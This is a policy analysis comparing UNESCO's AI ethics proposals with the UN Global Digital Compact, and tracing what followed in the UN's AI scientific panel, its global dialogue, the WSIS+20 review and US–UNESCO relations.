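| What UNESCO asked for | Paragraphs | Verdict | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rules consistent with human rights law | 22, 23(a), 52 | Met in general terms | Laws on digital technology will comply with international law |
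| Responsibility throughout the AI life cycle | 8(i), 22 | Met in general terms | An accountable approach from "pre-design" to decommissioning |
| Transparency and human oversight | 8(i), 55(d) | Met in general terms | States will promote both |
| Media and information literacy | 35(a) | Met in general terms | Curricula for all users by 2030 |
| No internet shutdowns | 29(d) | Met | States will refrain from them |
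| AI rules consistent with the Recommendation | 52 | Partly met | States take it "into account" |
| Impact assessments by platforms | 25(a) | Partly met | A call to companies, on human rights only |
| Redress, and a way to report harm from AI | 23(b), 25(b), 32(d) | Partly met | Remedies for human rights abuses; reporting on social media only |
| Open content moderation, free of gender bias | 32(b), 36(a) | Partly met | A call for openness, with nothing on gender bias in moderation |
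| Measurement of AI's effect on the environment | 11(e), 53 | Partly met | Efforts to address harm, but no measurement |
| Data governance as part of AI rules | 37, 42(a) | Partly met | Data standards against bias, in a separate chapter |
| Open rule-making, with statistics by gender | 8(k), 45(b) | Partly met | General promises, not specific to AI rules |
| Anonymity online and control over one's data | 39(c) | Partly met | Consent that people can withdraw, but no anonymity |
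| Teaching the ethical use of AI | 13(a), 60 | Partly met | Digital skills and AI training, without the ethics |
| Digital work anchored in UN agencies' mandates | 56, 69, 72 | Partly met | A supporting role for agencies, alongside new bodies |
| AI ethics officers | None | Absent | Nothing |
| Sufficient, independent funding for regulators | None | Absent | Nothing |
| A gender action plan in national digital policy | None | Absent | A gender perspective in connectivity strategies (11(g)) |
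| Readiness and Ethical Impact Assessments as monitoring tools | None | Absent | "Existing" mechanisms for building capacity (61) |
| Use of the Platform Guidelines | None | Absent | Online safety standards that take UN work into account (31(a)) |
| Attention to neurotechnology | None | Absent | A general promise to monitor emerging technologies (8(m)) |

By this count, states met five of UNESCO's requests, partly met ten and left out six. Dividing the submission differently would change the totals, but probably not the pattern, which is that states accepted broad principles and left out most of the measures an outsider could check, including AI ethics officers, gender action plans and Readiness Assessments. The promise on internet shutdowns is an exception, because outsiders can detect a shutdown.

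### Governance without a promise to regulate

UNESCO wrote its AI proposals under the heading "Regulation of artificial intelligence". The Compact's fifth objective is about "international governance", and states do not commit there to regulating AI. They come closest in paragraph 53, where they promise to "govern artificial intelligence in the public interest". A government could claim to do this with a national strategy and voluntary guidance for companies.

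Paragraph 23(a), in the chapter on human rights, is firmer. States promise that their laws on digital technology will comply with international law, including human rights law. This is close to UNESCO's main proposal. Paragraph 23(a) does not require countries without an AI law to pass one, and UNESCO's proposal did not explicitly ask every country for one either. UNESCO also assumed that somebody would enforce the rules and wanted regulators to have enough money to do it, but the Compact does not provide for AI regulators.

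Paragraph 52 adds little pressure, since a government need only have considered the Recommendation.

### The requests that states partly met

UNESCO wanted digital platforms to carry out risk assessments and Ethical Impact Assessments. In paragraph 25(a) of the Compact, states extended the request to all digital technology companies and developers but limited it to impacts on human rights. Under this paragraph, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants should look for discrimination and invasions of privacy. It need not ask whether employers could manage with a simpler tool, which is one of the first questions in UNESCO's method.

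The commitment on remedies is one of the more useful ones because it concerns what states themselves will do. In paragraph 23(b), they promise safeguards against human rights abuses, including "effective oversight and remedy mechanisms". UNESCO's request was broader and covered any harm from AI. If a faulty algorithm ruins a small business without violating anyone's rights, paragraph 23(b) offers the owner no remedy. The Compact's only reporting channel is for breaches of social media platforms' policies, so it doesn't help someone refused a loan by an algorithm.

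States were more cautious about platforms. They "call on" companies to be more open about content moderation and recommendation algorithms, and to develop "industry accountability frameworks" in consultation with governments and others. These frameworks should lead to "auditable public reports", but states did not say who would audit them. UNESCO had wanted platforms to answer to independent regulators and had presented the Recommendation as the end of the self-regulatory model, but paragraph 32(b) leaves much of that model in place.

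In the Compact, states mention efforts to address the environmental harm that digital technology may do, while UNESCO wanted governments to measure that harm. Guterres came closer to UNESCO's proposal in June 2026, when he called on every major AI company to measure and disclose its systems' use of carbon, water and land, as he recalled in a speech transcribed in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. But his appeal was to companies, not governments, and is not part of the Compact.

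In a few places, the Compact is more specific than UNESCO's April 2023 submission and includes measures the submission did not propose. In paragraph 36(c), states call on companies to build safeguards into the training of AI models and to label or watermark their output. They also encourage partnerships that give developing countries access to training data and computing power.

### UNESCO's place among the institutions

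UNESCO had asked for the mandates of UN organisations to become "the key anchor" of digital work. In paragraph 69, states kept the supporting role that the drafts had given UNESCO and three other UN bodies, "within their existing mandates". This protects UNESCO's existing work but does not give it the lead on AI ethics or any other subject.

In the Compact, states also set up an independent scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance (paragraph 56). They asked the Secretary-General to propose an office to coordinate digital work across the UN, built from his technology envoy's office (paragraph 72).

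These bodies differ in how much they conflict with UNESCO's request. UNESCO's submission mentioned no existing scientific panel that the new one would duplicate. The dialogue is closer to UNESCO's existing work, since the agency already ran a Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The office is closer still, because the UN's Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which UNESCO leads jointly with ITU, was already responsible for coordination between agencies.

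States tried to limit the overlap. The dialogue has to meet alongside existing UN conferences, and the office has to work closely with existing mechanisms. UNESCO had accepted that there might be new efforts, provided they complemented existing ones. The Compact meets that condition in principle, but it does not give agencies' mandates the central place UNESCO wanted.

### How people received the text

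Davies (2024), reporting for Euronews, described the Compact as a commitment to hold discussions on AI governance and on what technology companies should be held responsible for. This accurately describes the fifth objective, and it is also the main criticism from those who wanted rules. It is less accurate for the chapter on human rights, where states promised more than discussion.

Russia thought the UN was claiming too much. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, it proposed an amendment to the Pact for the Future stressing that the UN should not intervene in states' domestic affairs, and Belarus, North Korea, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria sponsored it. The Assembly declined to consider the amendment. However, the Compact already gave governments plenty of discretion, because in paragraph 64 they agreed to implement it while "respecting national policies and priorities".

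UNESCO's leadership still presents the Recommendation as more than one framework among several. At the opening of the first global dialogue in July 2026, Khaled El-Enany, who succeeded Azoulay as Director-General, called it "a common normative foundation". He said UNESCO was working with more than 80 countries to put principles into practice and had begun to consider a new global standard to protect children and young people. He did not mention the Compact. UNESCO evidently does not depend on paragraph 52 when it argues for the Recommendation, and the paragraph would not support a description as strong as El-Enany's.

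### Where the matching passages may have come from

Even where the Compact matches UNESCO's submission, UNESCO may not be the reason. Global Partners Digital (2024), which had lobbied over encryption in the Platform Guidelines, commented on the zero draft in April 2024. It advised the UN not to pre-empt the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, and to assess and report on the human rights effects of any new AI institution before creating it. It also wanted states to promote encryption and anonymity.

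UNESCO had asked for some of the same things a year earlier, including care over new institutions and respect for anonymity online. Its paper is not enough evidence to credit UNESCO with the rule that the dialogue must meet alongside existing conferences, because Global Partners Digital had made a similar request and many governments had warned against duplication in February 2024. UNESCO and Global Partners Digital agreed on anonymity, but neither got what it wanted.

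The mention of the Recommendation seems more distinctive, but it could instead have come from a General Assembly resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, adopted on 21 March 2024, eleven days before the zero draft. The United States led the drafting, and more than 120 other countries backed the text, according to Mishra (2024) in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. The Assembly took note of the Recommendation, the Readiness Assessment and the Ethical Impact Assessment by name, in a passage reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's archive of AI policy documents.

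Milambo had said that the Compact's AI chapter drew on a General Assembly resolution, and this was probably the one. The co-facilitators could therefore have found the Recommendation and the Readiness Assessment there without reading UNESCO's submission. UNESCO may have lobbied for the passage in the resolution, but that influence would not have come through the paper it sent in April 2023.

The resolution also makes the removal of the two assessment methods from the Compact look more deliberate. No state blocked the resolution's mention of them in March, but the co-facilitators took them out of the Compact in June. However, the resolution only took note of the methods, which is easier than promising to use them, and the early drafts of the Compact had gone further than taking note.

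### The panel and the dialogue in practice

The General Assembly settled the details of the two new bodies on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution does not mention UNESCO or the Recommendation. It mentions ITU once, because the first dialogue was to be held alongside that agency's AI for Good summit.

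States copied most of the Compact's paragraph 61, on building AI capacity, into the dialogue's agenda, along with the phrase about "robust human oversight". They did not copy paragraph 52. However, the agenda includes the ethical, cultural and linguistic implications of AI, which are among UNESCO's main subjects.

The resolution also encourages UN agencies to take the work of the new panel and dialogue into account when they help countries build AI capacity. This is nearly the reverse of UNESCO's request that new initiatives start from the agencies' mandates.

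UNESCO gained a role through the secretariat. A June 2025 United Nations draft, *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), left support for the two bodies to the UN system in general. States had added the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI by the July draft, and the final resolution kept it.

In practice, UNESCO then played a larger part than the resolution required. UN employees cannot sit on the panel, but UNESCO helped choose its members. UNESCO, ITU and the new coordinating office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the 40 seats, the Inquirer reported. UNESCO and ITU also coordinated the secretariat of the first dialogue, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

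That meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reported that delegations from 163 countries attended, along with more than 60 ministers. Participants had sent in over 1,500 written contributions beforehand. Capacity-building was the top priority for governments, while most other groups put safety first. The governments' priority may help UNESCO, whose assessments are a form of capacity-building that governments can request.

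The panel presented a preliminary report in which it warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, but it made no policy recommendations. The dialogue's two co-chairs saw agreement on AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries, human rights (especially the protection of children) and the need for cooperation. The abstract of their summary in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* does not mention UNESCO or the Recommendation. UNESCO did discuss the lessons of implementing the Recommendation at a separate session in Geneva, according to an event report by the Global Network Initiative, a group that works on human rights in the technology industry.

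UNESCO's leading role in the secretariat was temporary. The UN's new Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which resulted from paragraph 72, is taking over coordination for the second dialogue. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the meeting for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York. Its co-chairs will consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. Their work will inform a formal review of the Compact during the General Assembly session beginning in September 2027, when UNESCO's supporters will have another opportunity to strengthen the reference to the Recommendation.

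### The 20-year review of the information society summit

In December 2025, states also finished WSIS+20, a review of the World Summit on the Information Society. The summit's 2003 and 2005 meetings still guide much of the UN's digital work. The review shows that some states had become reluctant to endorse the Compact by name.

In a November draft published by the United Nations (2025), states were "reaffirming" both the Pact for the Future and the Compact. UNESCO had left similar words in place in its edits to an earlier draft. The preamble of the final text, the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), does not reaffirm either agreement. In it, states only welcome "the convening" of the 2024 summit at which they adopted them.

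The review still draws on the Compact. Paragraph 25 refers to the Compact's commitments on digital divides, and other paragraphs repeat its sentences on human oversight and human rights almost exactly. But the review's list of online dangers omits misinformation and disinformation, which appear in the Compact's list and were the subject of much of UNESCO's submission.

For UNESCO, the missing reaffirmation of the Compact matters more than the borrowed sentences. Paragraph 52 gets its political influence from the Compact as a whole, so a government that will not reaffirm the Compact is unlikely to feel much pressure from one of its clauses.

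The preamble to the review's outcome document still lists UNESCO's June 2025 consultations among the work on which states were building. States also asked the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which UNESCO helps to lead, to map the UN's existing capacity-building programmes and fill the gaps, partly through a fellowship for government officials. CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* reported some members' worry that this would duplicate existing work. UNESCO had made the same argument in 2023.

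### The United States and UNESCO

The United States left UNESCO at the end of 2018, so it took no part in adopting the Recommendation in 2021. It returned in July 2023, in time for the negotiations on the Compact. In July 2025, it gave notice that it would leave again at the end of December 2026.

The middle period was unusually favourable to UNESCO. The United States led the March 2024 resolution that took note of the Recommendation, and six months later it accepted a Compact that also mentions it. The General Assembly adopted both texts, so a US departure from UNESCO does not undo them. They will be among the few formal links between the United States and UNESCO's standard.

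They are unlikely to have much effect on the current administration. A US representative named Lovelace said of the scientific panel that "we will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that its members had not been chosen transparently. The US delegation also criticised the WSIS+20 outcome for advancing "divisive social themes such as climate change", according to the RCC, a communications organisation of post-Soviet states. The same objection would apply to the Recommendation, which has chapters on the environment and gender. Many of the companies that build the most capable AI models are American, and their government is now the least likely to press UNESCO's standard on them.
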